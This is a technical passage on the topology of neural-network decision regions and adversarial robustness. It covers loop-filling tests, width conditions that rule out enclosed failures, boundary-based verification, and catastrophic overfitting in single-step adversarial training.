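A network can assign the same label to every point on a path but have very low confidence in that label at some of them. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore look for paths along which the loss for the label stays below 0.001, so the network gives that label a probability of at least 99.9 per cent.

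The researchers start with two photographs that have a very low loss and find the point with the highest loss among 1,000 points on the line between them. An optimiser then lowers the loss at that point, moving it only at right angles to the line. For the photographs they show, one correction was enough, and the change to the image was almost invisible. When one image was adversarial, the loss stayed too high on both halves of the new path, so they repeated the correction on each half.

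A larger comparison tested 5,000 pairs of each kind, using only straight lines. For two photographs with the same label, the median peak loss along the line was 1.79, which corresponds to a label probability of about 17 per cent. For a photograph and an adversarial image, it was 5.99, or about 0.25 per cent. Balasubramanian and colleagues also saw the probability drop almost to zero between ordinary and adversarial images. These results and the bent paths that Fawzi and colleagues found suggest that adversarial images typically belong to the same region as real images of their new label, but that a straight line between them leaves the region.

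Vrabel and colleagues suspect that high dimension alone produces much of this connectivity. They divide the input space into small cubes and treat the output in each cube as an independent random draw. In d dimensions, a cube shares faces with 2d others. If d is 3,072 and one output in ten counts as similar, a cube has about 614 similar neighbours, so large connected clusters form easily. Percolation theory, the study of such clusters, implies that two random cubes with similar outputs are almost certainly connected when d is large.

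Real networks give similar outputs to nearby inputs, so the draws are not independent, and Vrabel and colleagues offer the result only as a conjecture about untrained networks. In one untrained ResNet-18, they connected two synthetic inputs by a path of four straight segments along which the loss stayed below 0.001.

Even in the idealised model, isolated pockets can exist when random pairs of cubes are connected. The chance that none of a cube's 6,144 neighbours is similar to it is 0.9⁶¹⁴⁴, or about 10⁻²⁸¹. But a grid with ten cubes along each axis contains 10³⁰⁷² cubes, so a vast number of them would be isolated.

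### Filling a loop

A connected region can have a hole that stops a loop from shrinking to a point. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) tests for such holes by trying to stretch a surface across a loop without leaving the region. A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it bounds such a surface.

The method starts with four images that have the same predicted label and joins them in a ring, using the path-building algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues. The four paths form a closed loop, which then stays fixed. The first candidate surface is a single four-cornered patch whose points are weighted averages of the four images. The program checks the labels on a grid of points across the patch. If any label is wrong, it divides the patch into four smaller ones and places the new corners, or vertices, at averages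 of the old ones. If a new vertex inside the loop has the wrong label, the program follows gradients until the label is right, then moves the vertex back as far as it can without losing the label.

A patch passes if every grid point on it has the right label. It also passes, without any check of its interior, if its four corners have the right label and lie within half a grey level of one another. This distance is the root-mean-square difference over all pixel values, on the 8-bit scale from 0 to 255. If any patch has still not passed after 14 rounds of subdivision, the loop counts as unresolved.

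Swaminathan and Akgün tested one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels on six trained networks, four convolutional and two transformer. The program filled all 6,000 loops, each within ten rounds. The first patch was enough for 41.5 per cent of the loops on Swin-T but only 6.5 per cent on DenseNet-121. The average surface had about 4,500 patches on Swin-T and about 24,000 on DenseNet-121.

For comparison, they used small networks for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 labels. An untrained network gives almost every image the same label, so they adjusted its scores by subtracting each label's average score over the test images.

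| CIFAR-100 networks | Loops tested | Loops filled | Share of the first surface with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2,000 | 2,000 | 82 per cent |
| Random weights, adjusted scores | 1,520 | 877 | 7 per cent |

The program can therefore fail, and trained regions are much easier to fill. The 643 unresolved loops do not prove that the random networks' regions have holes, because the program might have filled those loops with a different surface or a larger budget. The adjustment also changes the decision regions, so training may not explain the whole difference.

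### Known holes and the limit of resolution

To test whether the program could detect a real hole, Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region with 3,072 coordinates. Two of the coordinates must lie in a flat ring, and the other 3,070 can take any value. A loop around the ring cannot be filled inside this region, and the program correctly left it unresolved when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more. When the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, the program wrongly reported the loop as filled. In every test, it immediately filled a second loop that did not go around the hole.

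With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of half a grey level in every value adds up to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.11 for a CIFAR image and about 0.76 for an ImageNet input with 150,528 values. For nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images that Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary of a network with ordinary training lay within 0.1 of the image. A patch that passes on size alone can therefore be as wide as the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example.

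Swaminathan and Akgün rechecked two of the accepted Swin-T surfaces at 8,450 points and found six points with the wrong label, all in patches that had been accepted only because they were below the size limit. Reducing this limit from one grey level to an eighth multiplied the average number of patches by 36 on the loops that the program filled at every setting. At an eighth of a grey level, the program filled 118 of 121 loops, and the repair step failed on the other three.

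### Why a loop can miss a pocket

Even a perfect version of this test would not rule out enclosed failures. A simply connected region in three or more dimensions stays simply connected when a solid ball is removed from its interior, although it then surrounds a pocket. Any loop that avoids the ball is the rim of some surface in the original region. If the surface passes through the ball, some point p in the ball is not on the surface, because a surface made of finitely many patches has no volume and cannot fill a ball. The part of the surface inside the ball can be pushed directly away from p until it lies just outside the ball. The loop does not move, and it is now the rim of a surface that avoids the ball.

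This argument fails in the plane. A surface stretched across a loop around a disc covers the whole disc, leaving no point p to push from. This is why the diamond in the running example traps loops.

We can add a third coordinate to the example in two ways. With the margin |δ₁ − 0.5| + |δ₂| + |δ₃| − 0.2, the failure set is a small octahedron inside a cube. It is enclosed, but a loop around its middle can slide over the top and shrink to a point. If the margin keeps its old formula, which ignores δ₃, the failure set is a diamond-shaped column that runs from the bottom of the cube to the top. A loop around the column cannot shrink to a point without crossing it, but the column touches the edge of B and so is not enclosed. The loop test therefore detects the column but misses the octahedron.

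The artificial hole in Swaminathan and Akgün's control resembles the column because it extends without limit in 3,070 directions. Their results are evidence against such holes but provide little evidence for or against pockets.

Some enclosed failures do trap loops. In three dimensions, for example, a loop can pass through the hole of a doughnut-shaped failure. Detecting a ball-shaped one would require a closed surface around it, which could not shrink to a point without crossing the ball. For a CIFAR image, that surface would have 3,071 dimensions, too many for any mesh to cover.

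### Islands in a two-dimensional slice

Many pictures of decision regions show a flat slice through the input space. In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) take the plane through three training images with the same label, find the predicted label at 2,500 points on it, and count the connected pieces. They average the count over 500 such planes for each network.

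On CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, the average number of regions rises and falls with the error on test images. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli et al., 2022) likewise reports relatively few decision regions in very narrow and very wide networks. The count helps predict how well a network will label new images, but it is not the number of pieces in the full input space.

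Parts of a class region that look separate in a slice may be connected outside it. A horizontal cut through a suitcase handle, for example, shows two separate spots, although the handle is one piece. In Beise and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the negative label occupies two separate stretches of the line through the left-hand side of the square, below x₂ = −1/2 and above x₂ = 1/6, but both belong to one connected region of the plane.

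Two points in the same piece of a slice are connected, because a path within the slice joins them. Finding them in different pieces does not prove that they are disconnected, since a path that leaves the slice may still join them. Similarly, a failure that reaches the edge of B within a slice is not enclosed, but one that is surrounded by correct predictions in the slice may still reach the edge elsewhere, as the column does.

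A slice can also miss a region altogether. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) explain in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* that two flat subspaces usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. They used this rule to measure the dimension of the regions where a CIFAR-10 network is confident of a label, searching random slices of increasing dimension until they found inputs in those regions. Slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, because the regions extend in nearly every direction.

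A random plane is much less likely to hit a small pocket. Suppose a ball-shaped failure region has radius r and its centre is at distance R from the unchanged input, with r < R. A random plane through the input meets the ball with probability (r/R)^(d−2), which is r/R in three dimensions. With 3,072 coordinates, even a ball of radius 0.9R, which comes within 0.1R of the input, has less than a 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ chance of appearing in the picture.

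## When correct predictions can surround a failure

Random slices and loop tests can both miss a pocket of failures. Some networks, however, can't have such pockets because their layers are too narrow. In a plain stack of layers that use ReLU or a strictly increasing activation function, correct predictions can surround a failure only if some layer has more neurons than the input has dimensions.

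The network in the running example has two inputs and four hidden neurons, so it is wide enough to enclose a failure. Its failures form a single connected component, the diamond, which lies at least 0.3 from the edge of the square and is therefore surrounded by correct predictions.

### Layers that never widen

Nguyen and colleagues proved that every decision region of a network is connected if three conditions hold:

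- The first hidden layer is no wider than the input, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank, so its rows are linearly independent and the layer loses no more dimensions than its width requires.
- The activation function, which each hidden neuron applies to its weighted sum, is continuous and strictly increasing, and its values cover the whole real line.

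Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with zero, meets the third condition. ReLU does not, because it is flat for negative numbers. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), is strictly increasing, but its values stay between 0 and 1. A second theorem allows the sigmoid in networks with only one hidden layer.

The proof works backwards from the last hidden layer, where each decision region is convex and therefore connected. The activation function has a continuous inverse, so undoing it may change the region's shape but keeps it connected. Undoing the affine step replaces each point with all the points that the step maps to it. Because the matrix has full rank, these points always exist, and they form parallel flat sets, so the result is again connected. Repeating both steps for each earlier layer shows that the decision region in input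 space is connected.

Nguyen and colleagues show by example that none of the conditions is superfluous. In each case, the network has two inputs and one label's region falls into two pieces:

| Condition that fails | Hidden layers | Where the network predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Layers never widen | One neuron, then two (leaky ReLU) | x₁ + x₂ > 2, or x₁ + x₂ < −4 |
| Full rank | Two neurons that both depend only on x₁ (leaky ReLU) | x₁ > 1, or x₁ < −1 |
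| Strictly increasing activation | Two neurons, then two (ReLU) | Two areas with a band of the other label between them |

They consider the full-rank condition mild in practice because noise in the data and in training makes an exactly rank-deficient matrix very unlikely.

A connected region can still be enclosed by another connected region, as the diamond is in the running example. To rule out an enclosed failure, we also need to know that the wrong label's region continues beyond B.

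### Regions that never end

Beise and colleagues prove this missing property for networks in which no layer, including the output layer, is wider than the input, and in which the activation function is either ReLU or continuous and strictly monotonic. Every connected component of every decision region in these networks is unbounded, meaning that no box is large enough to contain it. If a component has a point inside a box, it must also have points outside, and because it is connected, it must cross the box's edge.

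This theorem does not require full rank, and it allows layers to widen as long as none is wider than the input. It therefore covers all three of Nguyen and colleagues' counterexamples, whose layers have at most two neurons. The regions in these counterexamples are disconnected, but every piece extends to infinity.

The proof starts from a fact about flat walls: d or fewer of them cannot close off a region in d dimensions. Two lines in a plane always leave a way out, whereas three can form a triangle. In the last hidden layer, a label's region has one wall for each rival label. The output layer has at most d labels, so there are at most d − 1 walls and the region there is unbounded. (This is why the output layer counts. With two inputs and four labels, even a linear classifier can confine one label to a triangle.)

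To carry this property back to the inputs, Beise and colleagues first pad every hidden layer to exactly d neurons and change the weights slightly so that every matrix is invertible. They choose these changes so that, inside the box, the label's region in the new network still has a component that lies within the original component. They then only need to prove the theorem for the new network.

If the activation function is strictly monotonic, the hidden layers together form a continuous one-to-one map from d dimensions to d dimensions. Brouwer's theorem on the invariance of domain states that such a map sends open sets to open sets. Now suppose that a component C of a label's region lay inside a box without reaching its edge. The argument leads to a contradiction in four steps:

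1. The image of C in the last hidden layer is bounded, but the label's region there is not. The image therefore has a boundary point y₀ that still lies inside the label's region.
2. Some input x₀, either in C or on its boundary, maps to y₀. By Brouwer's theorem, interior points of C map to interior points of the image, so x₀ must be on the boundary of C.
3. The network gives x₀ the label and, by continuity, gives the same label to a small ball of inputs around x₀.
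4. The ball is then part of C, so x₀ is not on the boundary of C after all.

ReLU needs a separate argument because it sends all negative numbers to zero and so is not one-to-one. If every neuron is on throughout C, the hidden layers act on C as a single invertible affine map, and the four steps work as before. Otherwise, take the earliest layer in which some neuron is off at some point of C. The earlier layers are affine and invertible on C, so we can move the input from that point along a straight line that lowers this neuron's weighted sum and keeps the others in its layer fixed. The neuron's output stays at zero, so the later layers and the label don't change. The line eventually leaves the box, so C reaches the edge.

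Grigsby and Lindsey give another proof for ReLU networks with a single output and at least two inputs. They also show that the surface where the output equals the decision threshold is either empty or unbounded.

### From decision regions to enclosed failures

A failure set can include ties, which belong to no decision region, and can combine the regions of several wrong labels. With a short additional argument, Beise and colleagues' theorem still excludes enclosed failures.

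Suppose a ReLU network has an enclosed failure, and let p be a point in it where a wrong label s scores at least as high as the correct label. The failure set has finitely many pieces, so we can surround this one with a thin shell of correct predictions. Let m be the lowest margin on the shell. We then remove every label except s and the correct one, and add m/2 to the score of s. At p, s now scores strictly higher than the correct label. It still scores lower everywhere on the shell, because it was at least m below the correct label there before the change. The region where the network predicts s therefore has a component enclosed by the shell. The hidden layers are unchanged and only two labels remain, so this contradicts the theorem if the input has at least two coordinates and no hidden layer is wider than the input. Under those conditions, the original network can't have an enclosed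 failure, regardless of how many labels it has.

A network without enclosed failures is not necessarily more robust. If the inputs people would give one label form two separate groups, a network that can only produce connected regions has to join the groups through inputs that people would label differently. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this connection can contain adversarial examples. They tested this with copies of one handwritten 1, using one label for rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction and another for rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. They trained a network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden leaky ReLU neurons on 2,000 images per label, and found an adversarial image of the nearly upright digit that the network labelled as strongly rotated. The network's confidence in that label was 0.99 at every point shown on straight lines from this image to two strongly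 rotated ones.

### One neuron more than there are inputs

The width limit is exact. With two inputs, three hidden neurons are enough to enclose a failure. Take three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to one another, u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and u₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), and let

g(δ) = ReLU(u₁·(δ − p)) + ReLU(u₂·(δ − p)) + ReLU(u₃·(δ − p)) − c

where p is a point in the plane, c is a positive number and the dot denotes the scalar product. At p, all three ReLU terms are zero and the margin is −c. In whatever direction δ moves away from p, at least one vector points within 60 degrees of that direction. The corresponding term is then at least half the distance from p, so the margin is positive at every distance greater than 2c, and the failure set is bounded.

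With p = (0.5, 0) and c = 0.2, the failure set is a regular hexagon. Its left and right sides lie on the lines δ₁ = 0.3 and δ₁ = 0.7, and its top and bottom corners are at about (0.5, 0.23) and (0.5, −0.23). The margin is 0.3 at δ = 0 and −0.2 at the centre of the hexagon, as for the diamond, but this network has one fewer neuron. Removing another neuron would make the failure set unbounded, because for any two vectors in the plane there is a direction in which neither ReLU term grows.

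The same construction works in d dimensions with d + 1 vectors that point from the centre of a regular simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on) to its corners. For a CIFAR-10 image, 3,073 neurons in one hidden layer are enough. Extra layers cannot make up for too little width. Beise and colleagues show this with a continuous function that equals −1 at the centre of a box and 1 on its whole boundary. A network of any depth within the width limit differs from this function by at least 1/2 somewhere.

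They also tested the limit by training networks to distinguish points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. A network can separate the spheres completely only if one label's region closes around the inner sphere. They used inputs with 2, 3, 8 or 20 coordinates and networks with 1, 2 or 10 layers, and repeated each setting 100 times. None of the networks whose layers were as wide as the input classified all five million test points correctly. With one more neuron per layer, some networks did, but none did in several of the settings with 8 or 20 coordinates. Enough width therefore makes an enclosed region possible but does not ensure that training produces one.

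### Image networks exceed the limit

ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 coordinates. Its first layer applies 64 filters at 112 × 112 positions, giving it 802,816 neurons, more than five times the width of the input. The layer could have at most 12 filters without being wider than the input, which is the theorem's limit. The theorem also does not cover connections that skip layers, which ResNet-50 has.

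Smaller networks can be within the limit. Beise and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and found that layers much narrower than the 784 inputs were enough to label every training image correctly. Such a network has no enclosed failures when B is a box that lets every pixel vary.

The conclusion can change if B lets only a few coordinates vary. If only a patch of nine pixels can change, the network becomes a function of nine inputs, and a layer of 100 neurons is far wider than that. Correct predictions may then surround a failure within the nine-dimensional set B, even though the failure region extends to infinity when the other pixels can vary too.

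Enclosed failures are possible above the limit, but they may not occur. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) counts the bounded components of the decision boundary in untrained networks with random weights. Among networks with one hidden layer, 8.1 per cent of those with two inputs had at least one bounded component, compared with 0.05 per cent of those with four inputs. The frequency also fell with input dimension in deeper networks. These results suggest that pockets are rare in large untrained networks, but training changes the weights to fit data and may create closed regions, as it did in the sphere experiment. Fawzi and colleagues built paths to ordinary images from failures that attacks found in trained networks, which is evidence that such failures are not enclosed.

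### Maps without a lowest point

The width limit does not depend on a network's weights. A wide network may well have no enclosed failure in a particular B, and we can sometimes prove this from a property of its map from inputs to scores.

Every enclosed failure contains a local minimum of the margin. The margin is zero or negative on the failure and positive just outside it, so its lowest value in that neighbourhood occurs on the failure. If the margin has no local minimum in the interior of B, no failure in B is enclosed.

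An *open map* sends every open set to an open set. An open function with a single output has no lowest point in the interior of B, because it maps a small disc around any interior point z to a set that includes values below its value at z. If a network is an open map from inputs to scores, the correct label's lead over each wrong label is an open map too. So none of these leads has a lowest point in the interior, and neither does the margin, which is the smallest of them.

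A *homeomorphism* is a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous, which is a stricter condition than being open. It sends the interior of a box to the interior of the image and the boundary of the box to the boundary of the image. An open map may send parts of the box's boundary into the image's interior, but every point on the image's boundary still comes from the box's boundary.

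A homeomorphism needs as many outputs as inputs, so a digit classifier with 784 inputs and ten scores cannot be one. Some networks are homeomorphisms by design, including invertible residual networks and neural ODEs, which compute their output by evolving the input under a differential equation. An open map can have fewer outputs than inputs. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network is an open map if its layers never widen, its weight matrices have full rank and its activation functions are continuous and strictly monotonic. These conditions are the same as those for connected decision regions, except that the activation function need not cover the whole real line, so deep sigmoid networks qualify. ReLU networks generally do not, because ReLU maps whole intervals to a single point.

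### Verifying only the edge

*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) had already used homeomorphisms to verify networks, and the 2023 paper adds open maps. The method takes only the edge of the input set and computes a region guaranteed to contain all the resulting outputs. If this region lies within a given set of safe outputs, the method returns "Safe" for the entire input set. Otherwise it returns "Unknown". For a classifier, the safe outputs are those in which the correct label scores highest. The method is valid because the correct label's lead over each other label reaches its minimum on the edge.

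Liang and colleagues require only that the set of safe outputs be simply connected, which is too weak a condition in three or more dimensions. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, which makes it a homeomorphism. Let the safe set be a large cube with a small bubble removed from its centre, and let the input set be a smaller cube around the bubble. The safe set is simply connected and contains the input cube's whole surface, but the inputs in the bubble are unsafe. Requiring the safe set to be convex is enough to exclude such cases. The safe sets in the paper's examples are convex because they are defined by upper and lower limits on outputs. The set of outputs where the correct label scores highest is also convex.

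One of their example networks has two inputs, hidden layers of four and three sigmoid neurons, and two outputs. Each input coordinate ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The first layer widens from two to four, so the network as a whole does not meet the conditions for an open map, but the part from the first hidden layer to the outputs does.

The calculation uses interval arithmetic, which derives guaranteed limits on a result from limits on the numbers that enter it. The first hidden neuron's weighted sum is 0.9499 − 0.3143x₁ − 1.2349x₂. Over the input square it ranges from about 0.175 to 1.725, and the sigmoid turns these limits into 0.544 and 0.849. The same step for the other three neurons gives a four-dimensional box that contains every possible output of the first layer. This box has eight faces. Because the remaining layers form an open map, it is enough to pass the faces through them one at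 a time and combine the results:

| Set passed through the remaining layers | First output | Second output | Guaranteed lead of the first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 0.895 to 1.275 | −0.290 to 0.278 | 0.617 |
| Eight faces | 0.904 to 1.264 | −0.266 to 0.245 | 0.659 |

If the outputs are the scores of two labels, both calculations prove that the first label scores higher throughout the square. The limits from the faces are tighter because each face fixes one neuron's value, so less uncertainty carries forward. The first output's range shrinks by 5.3 per cent and the second's by 10.1 per cent.

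### When the edge is cheaper

The method saves more computation when the input set has to be split into small parts. In another example, with five hidden neurons, Liang and colleagues needed 10,000 small squares to verify the whole input square but only 400 short segments to verify its edge. Because the hidden layer is wider than the two inputs, they tested the map itself, using interval arithmetic to show that its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it stretches small areas, is never zero on the square. They conclude that the map is a homeomorphism, but a nonzero determinant guarantees only that the map is one-to-one near each point. Points farther apart could still map to the same output. The nonzero determinant does make the map open, which is all the method needs.

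In the plane, dividing each side of a square into n parts gives n² smaller squares but only 4n edge segments, so the edge has fewer pieces once n is greater than 4. Running times for a two-dimensional neural ODE agree with this count. Without subdivision, a single pass over the edge took nine times as long as one over the square. With four parts per side, the edge was slightly faster, and verification on the edge succeeded. Verifying the whole square required seven parts per side. Over all attempts, the edge took 516 seconds and the square 1,856.

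Splitting each of d dimensions into n parts gives nᵈ boxes for the whole input set and 2d × nᵈ⁻¹ pieces for its edge, so the edge has fewer only if n is greater than 2d. For a CIFAR-10 image, n would have to exceed 6,144, which is far more than is feasible. Without any splitting, using the edge still gives tighter limits, but it takes 6,144 separate calculations instead of one. The largest networks that Liang and colleagues tested had 80 inputs and random weights. On their four networks with 50 or more inputs, using the edge narrowed the output ranges by an average of 2 to 23 per cent, depending on the network and the size of the input set.

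### When the property holds only on part of the set

Many networks are homeomorphisms on only part of the input set. For these networks, Liang and colleagues remove a subset A on which the network is a homeomorphism and verify the rest. A must not touch the edge of the input set, so that its boundary belongs to the part they verify. The earlier argument then extends the result to the interior of A.

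They illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, seven hidden neurons and two outputs. They divide the input square into 40,000 small squares and find that the Jacobian determinant is nonzero throughout 31,473 of them. Of these, 544 touch the edge and can't be removed, which leaves 9,071 squares to verify. The test for removable squares also takes time. On a larger network, the test took 10 seconds and verifying the remaining part took 25, compared with 47 seconds for verifying the whole set.

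If someone didn't check that the map is open, the edge method would return "Safe" for the running example despite the diamond, because all four sides of the square are safe. The theorem does not apply because the margin reaches its minimum, −0.2, at an interior point, (0.5, 0). A small disc around that point maps to −0.2 and numbers above it, which is not an open set.

At every other interior point, the margin falls in some direction and rises in the opposite one, so the margin is open there. We can therefore remove everything except the edge and a small square around (0.5, 0). The determinant test would not find this division, because ReLU has no derivative where it switches, but we can see it from the formula for the margin. The remaining part includes the centre of the diamond, so verifying it cannot return "Safe".

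## What summaries taken at the edge of a perturbation set miss

Liang and colleagues could ignore the interior of an input set because they had first proved a property of the network's map. Most robustness measurements lack such a proof. They reduce the network's behaviour on B to a single number, and several test only changes of the largest permitted size. The last column of this table shows the results of applying five common summaries to the running example, whose failures fill a diamond from (0.3, 0) to (0.7, 0).

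| Summary | Changes it covers | Shape that makes it reliable | Result for the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the largest change | One full-size step per input, usually FGSM | Two labels whose scores are affine on B | Correct at (1, 0), with margin 0.3 |
| Accuracy at the corners | All 2^d corners of the box | Convex robust region | Correct at all four, with margins of 1.3 and 2.3 |
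| First label change found by binary search | A few points on one ray | A single switch from correct to wrong on that ray | No label change between (0, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Robust accuracy at a fixed ε | Every change up to size ε | Any, if computed exactly | Not robust at ε = 1 |
| Exact robust radius | Every change up to the nearest failure | Any | 0.3 |

The first three summaries miss the diamond. An FGSM step usually ends at a corner of the box, so measuring accuracy at the largest change tests about one corner per input. If the scores are nonlinear, another corner may reduce the correct class's lead more. A correct prediction at the end of the step also doesn't show that predictions are correct along the rest of the ray.

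### Binary search finds a crossing, not always the first

Binary search, or bisection, starts with two points on a ray from the unchanged input, a near point with the correct label and a far point with a wrong one. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half with one correct end and one wrong end, and repeats. Ten rounds shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original length. A continuous margin must pass through zero between a correct end and a wrong end, so the search always converges to a point where the label changes.

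However, the search never tests points inside the half it discards. The label may change and change back there even if both ends are correct. Suppose the network in the running example also failed wherever δ₁ is at least 1.2, which is outside B, and the search ran along (t, 0) from t = 0 to t = 1.6. The network is correct at the midpoint, t = 0.8, so the search discards everything below it, including the diamond. It then converges to t = 1.2, which is four times the distance to the first failure.

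If the robust region is star-shaped about 0, each ray has at most one switch from correct to wrong, and binary search finds it. For other regions, testing many points in order along each ray is safer. Of 100 evenly spaced points between (0, 0) and (1, 0), 41 lie in the diamond.

Binary search does work if each test covers every change up to a given size. Bosman, Berger and colleagues use it to find robust radii in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. At each size ε, a verifier (a program that proves robustness or finds a failure) checks whether any change of size at most ε breaks the prediction. If there is no failure up to a larger size, there is none up to a smaller one, so the answer switches only once as ε grows. In the running example, the verifier would report a failure for every ε from 0.3 upwards, including ε = 1, even though the single point (1, 0) is classified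 correctly.

Bosman and colleagues applied this search to 12 networks for handwritten digits, with 200 possible perturbation sizes between 0.001 and 0.399. The search gives a range, and they record its lower end. For example, if the verifier proves 0.003 safe and finds a failure within 0.005, they record 0.003. Each image took an average of about 12 verifier runs and three and a half hours of processor time. In 61 of 2,301 cases, some runs exceeded their time or memory limits, which left a wider gap between the largest size proved safe and the smallest size with a known failure. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of traffic signs, verification required too much computation to give dependable results.

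### What lies beyond the nearest failure

Robust accuracy at a fixed ε is the share of inputs that the network labels correctly under every change up to size ε. Bosman and colleagues object that someone has to choose ε in advance, and that robust accuracy doesn't show how much change each input can tolerate. Two networks can both be robust at ε = 0.01 on 90 per cent of inputs, even if one fails on most of these at 0.011 and the other doesn't until 0.05. The full distribution of robust radii, meaning the largest change each input can tolerate, shows this difference.

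An exact radius rules out any nearer failure, but it gives no information about larger changes. If the failure set in the running example were everything to the right of the line δ₁ = 0.3, the radius would still be 0.3, but failures would fill 35 per cent of B instead of 2 per cent.

The radius is also an unreliable guide to robustness against random noise, as Scher and Trügler argue. They tested this on small data sets of flower measurements and radar signals, with 10,000 random perturbations per test input. Ranking the inputs by radius gave a partly different order from ranking them by the probability that noise changes the label, and the agreement between the rankings depended on the assumed noise strength. An input close to a small failure region can be as safe under noise as one further from a large region.

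### Correct at full size and wrong below it

Trained networks can behave like the running example. The clearest case comes from fast adversarial training, which saves time by training on one-step attacks instead of PGD. Partway through training, accuracy against PGD can suddenly fall to almost zero while accuracy against the one-step attack rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter reported this in 2020 and named it *catastrophic overfitting*.

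Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined what happens between the unaltered image and the end of the step. They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ε = 8/255. They made each training example with a random start followed by one step of fixed length. After catastrophic overfitting, the network classified images correctly at the full perturbation size ε but misclassified them over an interval of smaller sizes in the same direction. They call this *decision boundary distortion*.

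To measure it, they take the images that the network labels correctly both without any change and after a full FGSM step. Distortion is the share of these images for which some shorter step in the same direction gives a wrong label:

d = (images correct at both ends but wrong somewhere between) / (images correct at both ends)

They estimated it by testing 100 points along the step for each image. The input in the running example would count as distorted.

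Distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy against seven-step PGD dropped sharply. It was absent from epoch 45 to epoch 72, and robustness returned as soon as it disappeared. After epoch 72, robustness collapsed again and did not recover. The average size of the changes PGD found in each batch also fell during the collapse, as expected if failures had appeared well inside the edge of B. Two methods that train on multi-step attacks never showed distortion.

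Kim and colleagues blame the fixed size of the step. Their method divides the step into c equal parts, checks the network's label at the end of each part, and trains on the first point with a wrong label. If every label is correct, it trains on the full step. The table gives training times and the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images labelled correctly. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks.

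| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed-size step | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| One step with three points checked | 87.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 |

The collapsed network would look almost twice as robust as the other two if FGSM were the only test. It classifies more images correctly after the attack than before it. Kim and colleagues report that 84.4 per cent of images were classified correctly both before and after, so about another 11 per cent were misclassified before the attack and classified correctly after it.

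The remedy works because it sets the perturbation size separately for each image. When Kim and colleagues gave every image the average size their method had used in that epoch, training still collapsed. However, three checks can miss a short interval of misclassified points between the tested ones, and they cover only one ray from the image.

### Where along the step the failures lie

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy at several fractions of the FGSM step. They trained their network, also a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, with FGSM without a random start, and it collapsed around epoch 13. Before the collapse, longer steps reduced accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20 per cent of the full step and rose with longer steps. When they tracked accuracy at 20, 60 and 100 per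 cent throughout training, it was always lowest at 20 per cent after the collapse.

They also restarted training just before the collapse and tested the network after each batch (the group of images used for one update of the weights). Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell to zero between batches 140 and 392. Over the same period, accuracy against FGSM steps of all three tested lengths rose to nearly the same level, so these steps had become almost harmless. Accuracy at the 20 per cent step length began to fall only after batch 392.

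In this run, the network lost robustness before many failures appeared on the FGSM ray. The earliest failures must have been in other directions, where a scan of the ray would not find them. Kim and colleagues saw distortion and the loss of robustness begin together, so whether robustness is lost first may depend on the training method.

A collapse can occur without distortion. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained on a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and tries to step just past it, again using the ℓ∞ norm. Accuracy against PGD again fell to zero, but longer steps remained more damaging than shorter ones, and no new boundary appeared along the ray. The DeepFool attack failed because its steps had become too short to reach the boundary.

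One-step training appears to be more stable with the ℓ2 norm than with the ℓ∞ norm. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) compared the two on CIFAR-10 in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*. When they trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255, accuracy against 50-step PGD collapsed. When they trained with ℓ2 perturbations of size 32/255, accuracy stayed stable against PGD attacks of the same ℓ2 size.

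The comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm, because the steps also differ greatly in length. An ℓ∞ step that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, which is 14 times the ℓ2 limit of 0.125. Step length also affects ℓ∞ training. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's tests against attacks of size 8/255, FGSM training with steps of 5/255 gave 36 per cent accuracy, while steps of 6/255 gave 0.1 per cent.

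### A gap on one ray may not be a pocket

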